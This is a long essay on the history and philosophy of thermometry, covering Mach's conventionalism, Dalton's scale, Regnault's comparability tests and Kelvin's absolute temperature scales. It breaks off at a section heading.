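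Many physicists thought that gases escaped this difficulty because, unlike liquids and solids, they all expand in nearly the same way. Mach quotes a treatise of 1888 which argued that gases probably expand uniformly, since it would be stranger for all of them to vary in the same way. Their agreement is a good reason to use a gas, but it doesn't determine which rule to choose, because if hydrogen and air agree on the ordinary scale, they also agree on Dalton's. Mach also preferred gases because differences between kinds of glass hardly affect a gas thermometer. Mercury expands about seven times as much as the glass around it, whereas a gas expands 146 times as much.

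Dalton regarded his scale as true rather than conventional. He headed its column "True equal intervals" and supported it with four laws, which he called analogies. He claimed that, on the new scale, pure liquids expand as the square of the temperature above their freezing point or point of greatest density; that the volume of air and the pressure of steam each grow by equal factors for equal rises in temperature; and that a cooling body's excess temperature over its surroundings falls by equal factors in equal times. The common mercury scale fitted none of these laws exactly, and Dalton took his own scale's fit with all four as strong evidence for it.

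One of the laws could be made true by definition, but the others would then be claims of fact, and those claims proved false. Mercury freezes at −175 on the new scale by Dalton's law for liquids, but at about −56 by his law for air, with modern values for the gas. Dulong and Petit found that each substance behaves in its own way and rejected all of Dalton's laws, which Dalton himself later gave up. Mach thought that Dalton had framed his assumptions with "irresponsible caprice", but had no objection at all to the scale for air taken alone. These judgments are consistent because the measurements refuted the claim that four laws hold on one scale, and a rule for numbering the states of a single gas does not depend on that claim.

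### A limit in the numbers

On the ordinary scale, the pressure of an ideal gas falls by the same amount with each degree and reaches zero at −273.15 °C, which suggests that nothing can be colder. On Dalton's scale, each step down divides the pressure by the same factor, so no number of steps brings it to zero. Mach points out that physicists who had grown up with Dalton's scale might never have thought of a lowest temperature.

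The lack of a lowest number on Dalton's scale does not show that there is no coldest state, either. Both scales approach the same state of the gas, but only one has a last number there. Mach concludes that a limit in the symbols is not a limit in the thing symbolised. He draws a comparison with labels for musical notes. Labels based on frequency stop at zero, while labels based on the logarithm of the frequency run without end in both directions. Human hearing has a lowest and a highest note in either case, and neither set of labels reveals where they are.

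Other indicators led to other zeros. The same reasoning applied to the shrinking of mercury gives a coldest state at about −5,000 °C. Dalton and the Finnish chemist Johan Gadolin calculated another from the theory that heat is a fluid, *caloric*, which a body contains in proportion to its capacity for heat. They reckoned that a kilogram of ice has half the capacity of a kilogram of water, and that melting the ice takes 80 units of heat. If the melting point lies T degrees above the state with no caloric, the water holds T units and the ice holds T/2. The difference must be 80, so T = 160. But the same method gave a zero about 2,000 degrees below melting ice when applied to mercury, and between 830 and 1,720 degrees below when applied to mixtures of water and sulphuric acid.

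Mach says that if a gas lost all its pressure, we would have learned that gases make useless thermoscopes below that point. We could learn only from experience whether colder states exist. Physicists now accept a lower limit at −273.15 °C, but for thermodynamic reasons of the kind Kelvin's scale made available, and Mach's objection to inferring that limit from a straight line still holds.

### The search for a "real" temperature

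Mach holds that thermal states exist in nature, while temperature exists only through our definition. He sees the error about absolute zero as part of a more general habit among investigators, who had long looked for a natural or real temperature behind the readings, "a sort of Platonic Idea" that actual thermometers show only inexactly.

Even Dulong and Petit sometimes wrote this way. They remarked that glass at 300° shows how far its expansion departs from uniformity, and Mach asks by what criterion anyone could judge that. By their own figures, glass expands increasingly fast relative to air but increasingly slowly relative to iron. Mach also quotes a textbook's warning that physicists had only assumed, and never proved, that the pressure of a gas is proportional to its temperature. For Mach there is nothing to prove, because users of a constant-volume gas thermometer define temperature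 by that proportion.

Mach traces the illusion to the senses. We start from the feeling of warmth and then replace it with volume, pressure and other signs, which do not vary exactly in step with the feeling or with one another. The feeling remains central to our idea of heat, and we come to imagine a single property that all the signs represent imperfectly. Mach thought that Newton's "absolute time" arose similarly from the feeling of duration.

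This explains why people might believe in a real temperature whether or not there is one, so by itself it does not refute them. The argument from expansion is stronger, but it shows only that no comparison of expanding materials can pick out the right rule. A theory of heat might still do so. Mach makes an exception for William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who in 1848 saw the problem clearly and proposed a scale on another basis. Mach also admits that temperature numbers turned out to do far more than an inventory number should. He attributes this to "several fortunate circumstances", which is an unsatisfying explanation if the rule behind the numbers was arbitrary.

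### Poincaré's clocks

Time raises the same problem, because nobody can lay the hour from noon to one beside the hour from two to three to see whether they match. In *The Measure of Time*, first published in French in 1898, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré (1913) concludes that calling the two hours equal has only the meaning we give it by a definition. Poincaré took much from Mach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Poincaré* (2013), and he went further than Mach in explaining how people choose between definitions.

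Physicists first defined all the beats of a pendulum as equal in duration. But temperature, air resistance and air pressure affect a pendulum, so physicists corrected their clocks by the stars, which amounts to defining all rotations of the earth as equal in duration. Many astronomers later came to think that the tides were slowing the earth's rotation. This claim makes no sense if the earth's rotation defines equal times, so the astronomers must have been using some other definition.

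Poincaré shows that experience could contradict even the natural definition of equal times, that the same causes take the same time to produce the same effects. Two processes, far apart, might start together and end together. If both happen again later under nearly the same conditions, and again start together, but one ends clearly before the other, they cannot both have taken as long as they did the first time. The definition is also circular, because the speed of the earth's rotation is one of the conditions of everything that happens on earth, and we must already be able to measure time to know that this speed was the same on both occasions.

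Poincaré found the astronomers' actual definition of time in their evidence that the earth's rotation is slowing. They argued that tidal friction produces heat, so by the conservation of energy the earth must lose motion. They also argued that the moon seems to run ahead of the position Newton's law predicts, unless the earth's rotation is slowing. In effect, they were defining time so that the equations of mechanics are as simple as possible. For example, a puck sliding across smooth ice might cover one metre each second. By a clock whose seconds keep getting longer, the puck speeds up with nothing pushing it. Newton's laws could be rewritten for that clock, but they would be much more complicated. Poincaré therefore says that neither of two clocks is true or false, and that one is merely more convenient.

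Dalton had reasoned similarly when he argued that one scale made four laws simple. If the laws had held, Poincaré could have accepted them as a reason to use Dalton's scale, but not as evidence that its intervals were the "true" ones.

### Bridgman and the thermometer that cannot be wrong

The American physicist Percy Bridgman originated operationalism, which would count the mercury, alcohol and water readings as three different quantities. He wrote in 1927 that any concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). On this view, if length is what we measure by laying rigid rods end to end, then timing a pulse of light over the same distance strictly measures a different quantity, which should have its own name, such as length-2. Tal notes that Bridgman allowed one name for practical purposes as long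 as the results agree within experimental error.

If the operation defines the quantity, however, the operation is automatically reliable. For example, if "temperature" means what a mercury thermometer shows, Gmelin's reading of −120 °F in Siberia was right and Blagden had no error to correct.

An operationalist can answer that an operation includes the conditions for carrying it out. The definition concerns a column of *liquid* mercury, and Gmelin's had frozen, so he did not perform the defining operation. This answer works for most everyday errors, such as a cracked tube or a badly placed mark. But someone has to decide which conditions to include. Blagden excluded frozen mercury because alcohol thermometers, the trees and the birds all showed that the air could not be so cold. On a strict reading of Bridgman, the alcohol thermometer measured a different quantity, so it could not have been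 evidence about the one defined by the mercury thermometer.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Bridgman, Percy William (1882–1962)*, Bridgman later thought a concept need only connect indirectly with instrumental operations. The psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms*, in a passage reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, that "synonymous" cannot be taken literally and that nobody had a better word that was equally explicit. The looser requirement allows an alcohol thermometer's reading to count as evidence against a mercury thermometer's. But it also loses the doctrine's attraction, because an indirect connection no longer settles which reading is right.

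Mach's position is less exposed to this objection. His conventions fix a standard, and any particular thermometer can be wrong by that standard. The standard substance can also turn out to be unsuitable, as water did. Mach rules out only the question of whether the standard itself expands uniformly, because he thinks nothing could count as an answer.

### The travelling rod

Reichenbach and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to keep a conventional link between theory and measurement without reducing quantities to operations. Both were logical positivists, who held that a statement nobody could ever verify is neither true nor false. Tal describes their solution as a set of rules, called "coordinative definitions" or "correspondence rules", that connect theoretical terms with procedures.

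Reichenbach's standard example, from 1927, is the statement that a measuring rod keeps its length when someone carries it about. He took this to be an arbitrary rule for deciding when two lengths in different places are equal, because no experiment could test it. Suppose that everything travelling from Berlin to Paris, including the measuring rods, doubles in length. A table that is two rods long in Berlin would still be two rods long in Paris, so no comparison would reveal the change. Reichenbach called a force that distorts everything equally a universal force. Heat is not a universal force, because it stretches copper more than platinum, and a traveller who carried a rod of each would see them stop matching.

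The rule is narrower than Bridgman's definition. It fixes how "equal length" applies to distant objects but not the whole meaning of "length", so other procedures can measure length too. It also depends on the fact that two rods that match in Berlin still match in Paris, even if they went by different routes. If they did not, the rule would make a table in Paris both equal and unequal in length to one in Berlin, and Reichenbach would have had to choose a different rule.

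### Standards that change

If a coordinative definition is arbitrary, replacing it only changes how people use a word. Tal objects that scientists do not treat their standards this way. The designers of Coordinated Universal Time, the atomic scale that the world's clocks follow, took great care to keep it compatible with the older astronomical scales while greatly reducing the uncertainty. Similarly, nineteenth-century scientists chose air as a thermometric standard after long experiments, chiefly Regnault's, on how well each kind of thermometer reproduced its results. Tal thinks conventionalists saw mere convenience in such cases and overlooked the experiments.

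Poincaré can reasonably reply that a convention can be free and still have consequences that people discover only by experiment. An astronomer could keep treating the earth's rotation as uniform, but the moon, the planets and the best clocks would then all be speeding up together, and the astronomer would have to add the same unexplained acceleration to every theory of motion. Once the evidence reveals this complication, almost everyone prefers to change the standard. This explains why people revise standards in response to evidence, and even why they do so gradually, because a new standard that contradicted most earlier measurements would be very inconvenient. But it also makes "arbitrary" a misleading word for the choice.

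Reichenbach's own early work offers another reply. Padovani shows that in 1920, seven years before the rule about the rod, Reichenbach did not regard coordination as a free stipulation. He held that equations apply to the world only through *coordinating principles*, which are rules for connecting the mathematics with what we perceive. These principles come before any particular measurement, and without them an empirical statement has no definite meaning. But the coordination is mutual, since the equations determine what counts as a separate thing or quantity in the stream of perceptions, and experience restricts which equations we can use.

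Reichenbach's test of a successful coordination was *uniqueness*, meaning that different observations give the same value for a quantity. Dalton's scheme fails this test because two of his laws give different numbers for the freezing point of mercury. When such a conflict persists, Reichenbach thought, scientists may have to replace a principle that had seemed basic. They can keep their earlier results if the old principle approximates the new one. For instance, the earth's rotation slows far too little over a few days to matter, so astronomers could use observations timed by the old standard to argue for a better one. Reichenbach allowed that scientists might one day have to give up even the demand for uniqueness.

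A principle of this kind can fail, unlike the rule about the rod as Reichenbach later described it. But requiring uniqueness does not let us choose between scales that are monotone transformations of each other. If every good procedure gives a bath's temperature as 50 on the ordinary gas scale, we can relabel them all to give 53.9, and the results will agree just as well. The test rules out Dalton's combination of laws but not the scale for air that Mach found unobjectionable.

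## Testing thermometers without knowing the true temperature

Long before Mach concluded that no temperature scale is the real one, experimenters had tried to find out which thermometer came closest to the true temperature. One way was to calculate the temperature of a bath from a theory of heat and see which thermometer showed that number. In the 1840s the French physicist and chemist Henri Victor Regnault developed a test that did not require knowing the true temperature. He checked only whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other.

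### The method of mixtures

Suppose we mix equal weights of ice-cold and boiling water in an insulated vessel. On a scale from 0 to 100 the mixture should settle at 50, because the cold half gains the heat that the hot half loses. If we mix a weight m₁ of water at temperature t₁ with a weight m₂ at t₂, the result should be the weighted average,

t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂) / (m₁ + m₂),

so one part of boiling water and nine parts of ice-cold water should give 10. The experimenter then checks whether a thermometer in the mixture shows the calculated number. This *method of mixtures* is attractive because the calculation needs only the two fixed points and a balance to weigh the water. It seems to supply exactly what was missing in step four of Chang's argument, a value of X that does not come from a thermometer.

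Freundlich, in *La mesure de la température*, traces the method to the English mathematician Brook Taylor, who reported in 1723, without giving figures, that a linseed-oil thermometer passed the test. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black got an equally good result for mercury in about 1760.

Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, argues that Black's work first made it possible to distinguish a thermometer from a thermoscope. Makers had put numbers on their tubes for decades, but those numbers need not have indicated more than an order. As long as nothing else depended on the size of the gap between 40 and 50, no claim about that size could be wrong. Black distinguished the quantity of heat in a body from its temperature, which earlier writers had usually conflated. If heat is a quantity that passes from one body to another, the size of a temperature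 difference has consequences. For example, a pound of water that cools by ten degrees should be able to warm another pound by ten degrees.

The rule for mixtures depends on these differences. If it holds for every proportion of hot and cold water on one scale x, it also holds on any scale of the form λx + μ, but on no other monotone transformation of x. The rule would therefore identify a single interval scale, which no comparison of expanding liquids could do. Sherry thinks this history is a better guide than formal theories of measurement to whether mental attributes are quantities.

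### De Luc's comparison

De Luc, who later sat on the Royal Society's committee, published a much more thorough test in 1772. He used a scale with 0 at melting ice and 80 at boiling water, and compared thermometer readings with the calculated heat of mixtures at five-degree steps. He wrote the heat of ice-cold water as z, an unknown amount, and the heat of a half-and-half mixture as z + 40. He didn't need to know z, because the calculation uses only differences. NYU reproduces his readings for the half-and-half mixture.

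| Thermometer | Reading | Below the calculated 40.0 by |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 | 1.4 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 | 2.2 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 | 2.8 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 | 3.0 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 | 5.1 |
| Spirit (alcohol) | 33.7 | 6.3 |
| Water | 19.2 | 20.8 |

Mercury came closest to expanding evenly in De Luc's test, and he was sure that nature had given us this metal for making thermometers. By about 1800, most physicists agreed with him. Even mercury did not expand quite evenly, however. A mercury thermometer fell by 5.3 of its own degrees as the calculated temperature dropped through the five degrees just below boiling, but by only 4.6 through the last five above melting ice.

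De Luc assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm water through each of these five-degree steps. In other words, he assumed that the *specific heat* of water, the heat needed to warm a given weight of it by one degree, is the same at every temperature. Suppose instead that it changes steadily, in proportion to 1 + kt, where t runs from 0 to 100. Equal weights of ice-cold and boiling water then settle at the temperature t for which

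t + kt²/2 = ½ (100 + 5,000k).

With k = 0, this gives De Luc's answer of 50. The mixture settles at 52.3 if the specific heat rises by 20 per cent between the fixed points (k = 0.002), and at 47.2 if it falls by 20 per cent.

De Luc's mercury reading of 38.6 out of 80 equals 48.25 out of 100. This is the true temperature if k is about −0.0013, which means that the specific heat of water falls by about 13 per cent from the ice point to the boiling point. The same value of k reproduces the rest of his mercury readings to within about 0.1 degree. His results therefore fit two descriptions almost equally well. Either water has a constant specific heat and mercury expands a little unevenly, or mercury is a perfect thermometer and the specific heat of water falls as it warms.

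To choose between these descriptions, De Luc would have needed to measure how much heat water needs at different temperatures, which requires a trustworthy thermometer. Mixing another liquid would not have settled the question. If mixing hot and cold oil gave a different scale from mixing hot and cold water, the specific heat of at least one of the liquids must vary with temperature, but he could not have told which from the experiment.

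According to modern measurements, the specific heat of water changes by only about 1 per cent between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's assumption was nearly true. A mercury thermometer should have read very close to 40 in his mixture. Most of the 1.4-degree shortfall probably came from the experiment itself, perhaps from heat lost during mixing, but De Luc had no way to know this in 1772.

### Objections from two theories of caloric

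The assumption seemed natural until people developed more detailed theories of heat. Dalton followed the Scottish physician William Irvine, who held that the caloric in a body equals its capacity for heat multiplied by its absolute temperature. If the capacity falls while the amount of caloric stays the same, the temperature rises, as the water level would in a bucket that narrowed. Dalton noted that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed. He inferred that their capacity falls and their temperature rises, so a half-and-half mixture must be hotter than De Luc calculated. Dalton wrote in 1808 that "it is of little use to mix water of 32° and 212°" until someone settled whether the specific heat was constant.

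The French mineralogist René-Just Haüy reached the opposite conclusion in 1803. He followed Lavoisier, who thought that some of the caloric entering a body combines with its matter without making it hotter. Haüy held that this combined caloric makes the body expand, while the remaining, free caloric raises its temperature. In cold water the molecules are closer together and attract one another more strongly, so more of the incoming caloric goes into pushing them apart. On this view, the cold half of a mixture needs more heat to warm by one degree than the hot half gives up in cooling by one degree, so the mixture ends up cooler than De Luc calculated.

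The mercury thermometer was even less accurate than De Luc's figures suggested if Dalton was right, but more accurate, and perhaps exact, if Haüy was. Both men believed in caloric and had plausible accounts of how it behaves, but neither could measure the effect he described. Gay-Lussac stated the general difficulty in a memoir of 1802, translated in *The Expansion of Gases by Heat* (Dalton, Gay-Lussac and colleagues, 1902). He wrote that people generally believed equal divisions on a thermometer correspond to equal additions of caloric, but that this view was "supported by no very positive fact".

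### Laplace's case for gases

Gases seemed to offer a solution. In experiments published in 1802, Dalton found that air, hydrogen, oxygen and two other gases all expanded by nearly the same amount between 55 °F and 212 °F, about 325 parts in 1,000. He thought that solids and liquids expand unequally because chemical attraction resists the heat, by a different amount in each substance. In a gas this attraction is weak, so expansion should depend more simply on heat. Dalton also found that air expanded by 167 parts over the first half of this range and only 158 over the second. But he measured the range with a mercury thermometer, so the difference could be due to the air or to the mercury.

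Chang points out that even if temperature alone determines how much a gas expands, equal rises in temperature need not produce equal expansions, because not all functions of one variable are linear. The volume might grow with the square of the temperature, for example.

In 1821 Laplace tried to fill this gap with a calculation. He supposed that each molecule of a gas holds an amount c of free caloric, which makes it repel other molecules. The repulsion between two molecules is proportional to c², and the pressure between neighbouring layers of gas also depends on the density ρ of each layer. The pressure is therefore

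P = K₁ρ²c²,

where K₁ is a constant. Laplace took temperature to be the density of the caloric in the space between molecules, which they constantly emit and absorb. He argued that this depends on the caloric in the surrounding gas, ρc, and on how much each molecule has to give up, c, so that

T = K₂ρc².

Dividing one equation by the other gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. The density of a fixed quantity of gas is inversely proportional to its volume V, so P = KT/V. At constant pressure, the volume is proportional to the temperature, so an air thermometer shows true temperatures.

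The algebra is correct, but it starts from guesses about things nobody could observe. Laplace did not know the exact force between particles of caloric, which he needed to make the theory quantitative. He also identified temperature with the density of an invisible fluid, so no experimenter could measure T independently and compare it with V. Physicists later gave up caloric. The equation has the same form as the modern gas law, but Laplace's argument was not a good reason to trust the air thermometer.

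### Regnault's test of comparability

According to Freundlich, Regnault responded to this history by trying to measure without relying on any hypothesis about heat. Regnault reasoned that a thermometer that shows the true temperature must at least give the same reading whenever the circumstances are the same, and that all thermometers of an accurate type must agree with each other. He called this property *comparability*. To test it, an experimenter builds several thermometers of one type, varying some feature of their construction, and puts them in the same bath.

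Regnault varied the glass in mercury thermometers. Each instrument matched the others at 0 and 100 by construction. These are some of the readings he published in 1847, with an air thermometer to label the baths:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Difference between the mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
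| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The last column does not depend on whether the air thermometer is right. Readings of 360.50 and 354.00 for the hottest bath cannot both be correct, whatever its true temperature. Someone who owned only ordinary-glass thermometers would have noticed nothing wrong up to 250 degrees, where they stayed within about 0.3 degrees of the air thermometer.

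In *A Treatise on Heat* (1849), Dixon attributed the disagreement to the glass. Different kinds of glass expand at different rates, and these rates change differently at high temperatures. These irregularities hardly matter in an air thermometer, because air expands so much more than mercury.

According to Freundlich, glasses of the same composition gave different readings if their makers had heated them differently, so a defender of mercury could not make the thermometers agree just by choosing a standard composition. De Luc had met a similar problem with alcohol thermometers, which disagreed when their alcohol differed in strength. Choosing a standard strength would have helped only if makers could measure strength precisely. Any type of thermometer can pass the test if it is defined so narrowly that it includes only one instrument, since that instrument has no others to disagree with.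 Passing is therefore more impressive when the instruments differ more in how they are made.

Regnault compared air thermometers filled to different pressures, and he also compared air with another gas. One air thermometer had a pressure of 763 mm of mercury at the ice point, and another, filled with thinner air, had a pressure of 583 mm. In the hottest bath, their pressures rose to 1,697 and 1,297 mm. Each was about 2.22 times its pressure at the ice point, so the two thermometers gave nearly the same temperature.

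| Thermometer compared with air | Air reading | Other reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air at lower density | 155.99 | 155.82 | 0.17 |
| Air at lower density | 212.25 | 212.27 | −0.02 |
| Air at lower density | 281.07 | 280.85 | 0.22 |
| Air at lower density | 339.68 | 339.39 | 0.29 |
| Sulphurous acid gas | 137.24 | 136.78 | 0.46 |
| Sulphurous acid gas | 195.42 | 194.21 | 1.21 |
| Sulphurous acid gas | 260.84 | 258.75 | 2.09 |
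| Sulphurous acid gas | 320.68 | 317.73 | 2.95 |

The two air thermometers never differed by more than 0.29 degrees, but the sulphurous acid thermometer read further below them as the bath got hotter. Sulphurous acid gas is now called sulphur dioxide. NYU labels the gas sulphuric acid and Freundlich calls it carbon dioxide, but *High Temperatures*, an old textbook on measuring heat, and Thomson's 1848 paper both call it sulphurous acid. Regnault's carbon dioxide thermometer actually stayed within about 0.2 degrees of the air thermometer, as did his hydrogen thermometer.

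These gases do not expand at exactly the same rate. Between the ice and steam points, the pressure of air rises by about 0.3665 of its initial value, and that of sulphurous acid by about 0.3845. This difference alone does not make the thermometers' readings differ, because each instrument has its own marks at 0 and 100. The readings differ only if a gas's rate of expansion, compared with that of air, changes along the scale, as it does for sulphurous acid.

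### One bath, one temperature

The conflict between the readings of 360.50 and 354.00 counts against mercury only if the bath has a single temperature. Chang calls this assumption the *principle of single value*. Under this principle, a real property cannot have two different values at once in the same circumstances.

Logic does not require the principle. One could say without contradiction that the bath has one temperature for crystal and another for ordinary glass, and a strict operationalist would say something similar. Experience cannot establish the principle either, because whenever two instruments disagree, we conclude that at least one is wrong, never that the property had two values. Chang thinks we cannot accept something as part of reality if it violates a principle of this kind, but he grants that the principles we hold may be false and thinks we should try to improve them. Reichenbach's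 requirement that a coordination be unique is much the same principle.

The principle makes comparability necessary for accuracy, because if two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong. Comparability is not sufficient, though, since thermometers that agree could both be wrong by the same amount.

### Fewer assumptions to blame

De Luc and Regnault both determined a temperature in more than one way and checked whether the results matched. Chang calls this *overdetermination*. If the results match, they support the assumptions behind them, and if they do not, at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

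When a thermometer fails a test, it is hard to find out what went wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can condemn "only a whole theoretical group", never a single hypothesis. When De Luc's mercury thermometer read 38.6 instead of 40.0, the fault could lie with the mercury, the assumption that specific heat is constant, or the assumption that no heat was gained or lost in mixing. Dalton and Haüy could therefore accept his readings and reject his conclusion.

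A failure in Regnault's test has fewer possible explanations. Chang calls the method *minimalist overdetermination* because it removes as many extra hypotheses about unobservable things as possible. Regnault still had to assume that both bulbs were equally hot, that his pressure gauges worked, and that he had allowed correctly for the expansion of the glass. But he did not need to know what heat is or how much of it water absorbs.

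Dulong and Petit found that mercury thermometers read more than 7 degrees above air thermometers at about 300 degrees, but an error in one borrowed number could account for most of the gap. They apparently calculated their air temperatures with Gay-Lussac's figure for the expansion of air, 0.00375 of the volume at the ice point for each degree. Later measurements put it near 0.003665. At 300 degrees, air has therefore expanded by 300 × 0.003665, or 1.0995 times its volume at the ice point. Dividing this by Gay-Lussac's figure gives 1.0995 / 0.00375, or about 293 degrees, which is about 7 degrees too low.

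It may not be the whole explanation. Dalton and colleagues' volume also describes how Gustav Magnus, in Berlin, used a better figure for the expansion of air and still roughly confirmed Dulong and Petit's result. Dulong and Petit's glass may also have mattered, since Regnault's mercury thermometer made of crystal read 5.72 degrees higher than the air thermometer at 300 degrees. The comparison between the two mercury thermometers avoids this dispute, because neither reading depends on how fast air expands.

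### Mercury thermometers inside the apparatus

Regnault used mercury thermometers in these experiments, although his results discredited them. Thin tubes connected the heated bulb of air to the pressure gauge, and the air in them was cooler than the air in the bulb. To correct for this, he measured the temperature of the tubes with mercury thermometers.

Chang defends this on several grounds. The tubes held little air, so an error in measuring their temperature had little effect. They were also fairly cool, and mercury thermometers agree well with each other and with air thermometers between 0 and 100 degrees. And Regnault judged the air thermometers by whether their final readings agreed, not by whether he could justify each step that led to them.

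*High Temperatures* gives 0.3 degrees as the largest difference between mercury thermometers below 100 °C. If the tubes had 1 per cent of the bulb's volume and were at 20 °C while the bulb was at 340 °C, an error of 0.3 degrees in the tubes' measured temperature would change the calculated temperature of the bulb by about 0.01 degrees. That is far less than the 0.29 degrees by which the two air thermometers differed.

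This is a stronger defence than the appeal to the final readings. If a mistake about the tubes shifted both air thermometers by the same amount, they would still agree, so the comparability test would not detect it. Regnault could use mercury here because its errors were too small to matter, which he could show by comparing mercury thermometers with each other at low temperatures.

### When agreement does not choose

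Regnault's test ruled out mercury as a standard for high temperatures, but not air. It could have turned out differently. Every type of thermometer might have failed, leaving him with no standard to recommend, or several types might have passed and still disagreed with each other, in which case comparability would have given no reason to prefer any of them. Chang acknowledges that using few assumptions makes any result more trustworthy but doesn't guarantee that the test will settle the question.

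Sulphurous acid came close to being such a rival. Its disagreement with air shows that gas thermometers as a whole are not comparable, but not that sulphurous acid thermometers disagree among themselves. Air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide agreed with each other, and sulphurous acid is close to turning into a liquid, but these are further reasons for preferring air, not results of the comparability test.

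Later, more precise measurements revealed disagreements among the gases that Regnault had found to agree. *High Temperatures* reports measurements by Pierre Chappuis at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris. At 50 degrees on a hydrogen thermometer, a nitrogen thermometer read 0.009 degrees higher than hydrogen and 0.059 higher than carbon dioxide. The gaps were tiny but systematic, so chance could not explain them. The Bureau had to choose a gas, and it chose hydrogen at constant volume, with a pressure of 1,000 mm at the ice point.

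How much agreement is enough is also a matter of judgement. Regnault could regard differences of 0.2 degrees as within his experimental error, but Chappuis could not. Mapping Ignorance notes that one can always think of another feature of the instruments to vary. NYU adds that Regnault's comparisons went only to about 340 °C, so they were little help for measuring the heat of a furnace.

Within that range, Regnault had shown that changing the density of the air hardly affected the reading, while changing the glass shifted the readings of mercury thermometers by several degrees. This was a good reason to use air without relying on any theory of caloric. But he had not shown that air expands uniformly with temperature, because air thermometers that agree on the ordinary scale also agree on Dalton's. Air thermometers would also still agree if they all shared the same error, just as psychological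 tests can agree because they share a bias.

Regnault's work also removed one of the older reasons for thinking that air gave true temperatures. Dixon explains that physicists had once supposed that a gas expanded in proportion to the heat that caused the expansion, largely because all gases seemed to follow the same simple law. Regnault and the Swedish physicist Fredrik Rudberg showed that the law was only approximate. Regnault found that air expands slightly more per degree under greater pressure. Dixon concluded that air was still the best standard, but that it differed from other expanding substances only in being more sensitive.

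Thomson agreed that the air thermometer was very useful in practice. But defining a scale rigorously still required specifying a particular gas at a particular pressure, and in 1848 he called the existing scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference".

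## Defining temperature by theory: Kelvin's absolute scale

In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), Thomson called the air thermometer's scale arbitrary and asked whether any principle could give a scale that does not depend on a particular substance. He rejected defining equal degrees by equal additions of heat, because specific heats vary, and found a better principle in a theory of engines that the French engineer Sadi Carnot had published in 1824.

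### Carnot's ideal engine

A heat engine takes in heat from a hot body, gives out heat to a cold one, and does mechanical work in the process. Carnot imagined an engine consisting of a gas in a cylinder with a piston. In NYU's account it has four strokes:

1. The cylinder touches the hot body. The gas takes in heat and expands at a constant temperature, pushing the piston out.
2. The cylinder stands alone. The gas keeps expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
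3. The cylinder touches the cold body. The piston compresses the gas, which gives out heat at a constant temperature.
4. The cylinder stands alone again, and further compression warms the gas to its starting temperature.

The gas does more work when it expands than the piston does in compressing it, and the difference is the engine's output. The engine is ideal if it is *reversible*, which requires no friction and that heat pass only between bodies at the same temperature. When a reversible engine runs backwards, the same amount of work carries the same heat from the cold body back to the hot one. Thomson compared it to a water-wheel, which raises water when turned backwards.

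Carnot showed that all ideal engines working between the same two bodies get the same work from the same amount of heat, whatever substance is in the cylinder. Suppose an engine using steam did more work than one using air. The steam engine could then drive the air engine backwards, returning all the heat to the hot body, and the two engines together would produce work from nothing.

This result made possible a new kind of scale, which used an ideal engine to assign numbers to temperatures without relying on an existing temperature scale. An experimenter can measure heat by the weight of ice it melts, for example, and work by the height to which it lifts a weight, so neither measurement requires a thermometer.

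### Two definitions

Thomson's 1848 definition sets the size of a degree so that a unit of heat passing through an ideal engine from a body at T degrees to a body at T − 1 produces the same work, whatever the value of T.

Thomson could only estimate how this scale compared with the air thermometer's. Carnot's theory allowed him to calculate the work from the properties of steam, but Regnault had not yet measured the density of steam, so Thomson assumed that steam obeyed the simple gas laws. If the scales agree at 0 and 100, air thermometer readings of 20, 150 and 200 become 22.2, 141.9 and 180.4 on Thomson's scale.

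Carnot had also assumed that heat passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes over a wheel. Experiments by the English physicist James Joule convinced Thomson by 1851 that an engine converts some of the heat into work, so it gives out less than it takes in. In 1854 Joule and Thomson, in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion*, proposed a second definition. If an ideal engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

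T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

For example, an ideal engine that takes in 1,366 units of heat at the steam point gives out about 1,000 at the ice point. The absolute temperature of the steam point is therefore 1.366 times that of the ice point. If we also call the difference between them 100 degrees, the ice point is at 100 / 0.366, or about 273 degrees.

The first scale is a logarithm of the second. Measured in units of heat, the engine's work is

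W = Q₁ − Q₂ = Q₁ (1 − T₂/T₁).

The 1848 definition requires the same W from the same Q₁ for every degree, so T₂/T₁ must also be the same for every degree. Each step down the first scale therefore multiplies the temperature on the second by the same factor, about 0.9969. In a note of 1881 to a reprint of *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale*, Thomson gave the relation as

S = 100 × (ln T − ln 273) / (ln 373 − ln 273),

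where S is the temperature on the first scale and T is the temperature on the second.

| Second scale (1854) | First scale (1848) |
|---|---|
| 373 | 100 |
| 273 | 0 |
| 136.5 | −222.1 |
| 27.3 | −737.8 |
| 2.73 | −1,475.5 |
| 0 | Minus infinity |

Thomson's first scale, like Dalton's, has no lowest value. The two scales have the same form for an ideal gas. Thomson remarked in 1848 that −273 on the air thermometer was "a point which cannot be reached at any finite temperature, however low".

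The formula gives 176.1 for an air-thermometer reading of 200, rather than the 180.4 that Thomson first published. By 1854 he and Joule had found that hot steam must be denser than the gas laws imply, which accounts for most of the difference.

### The remaining choice of function

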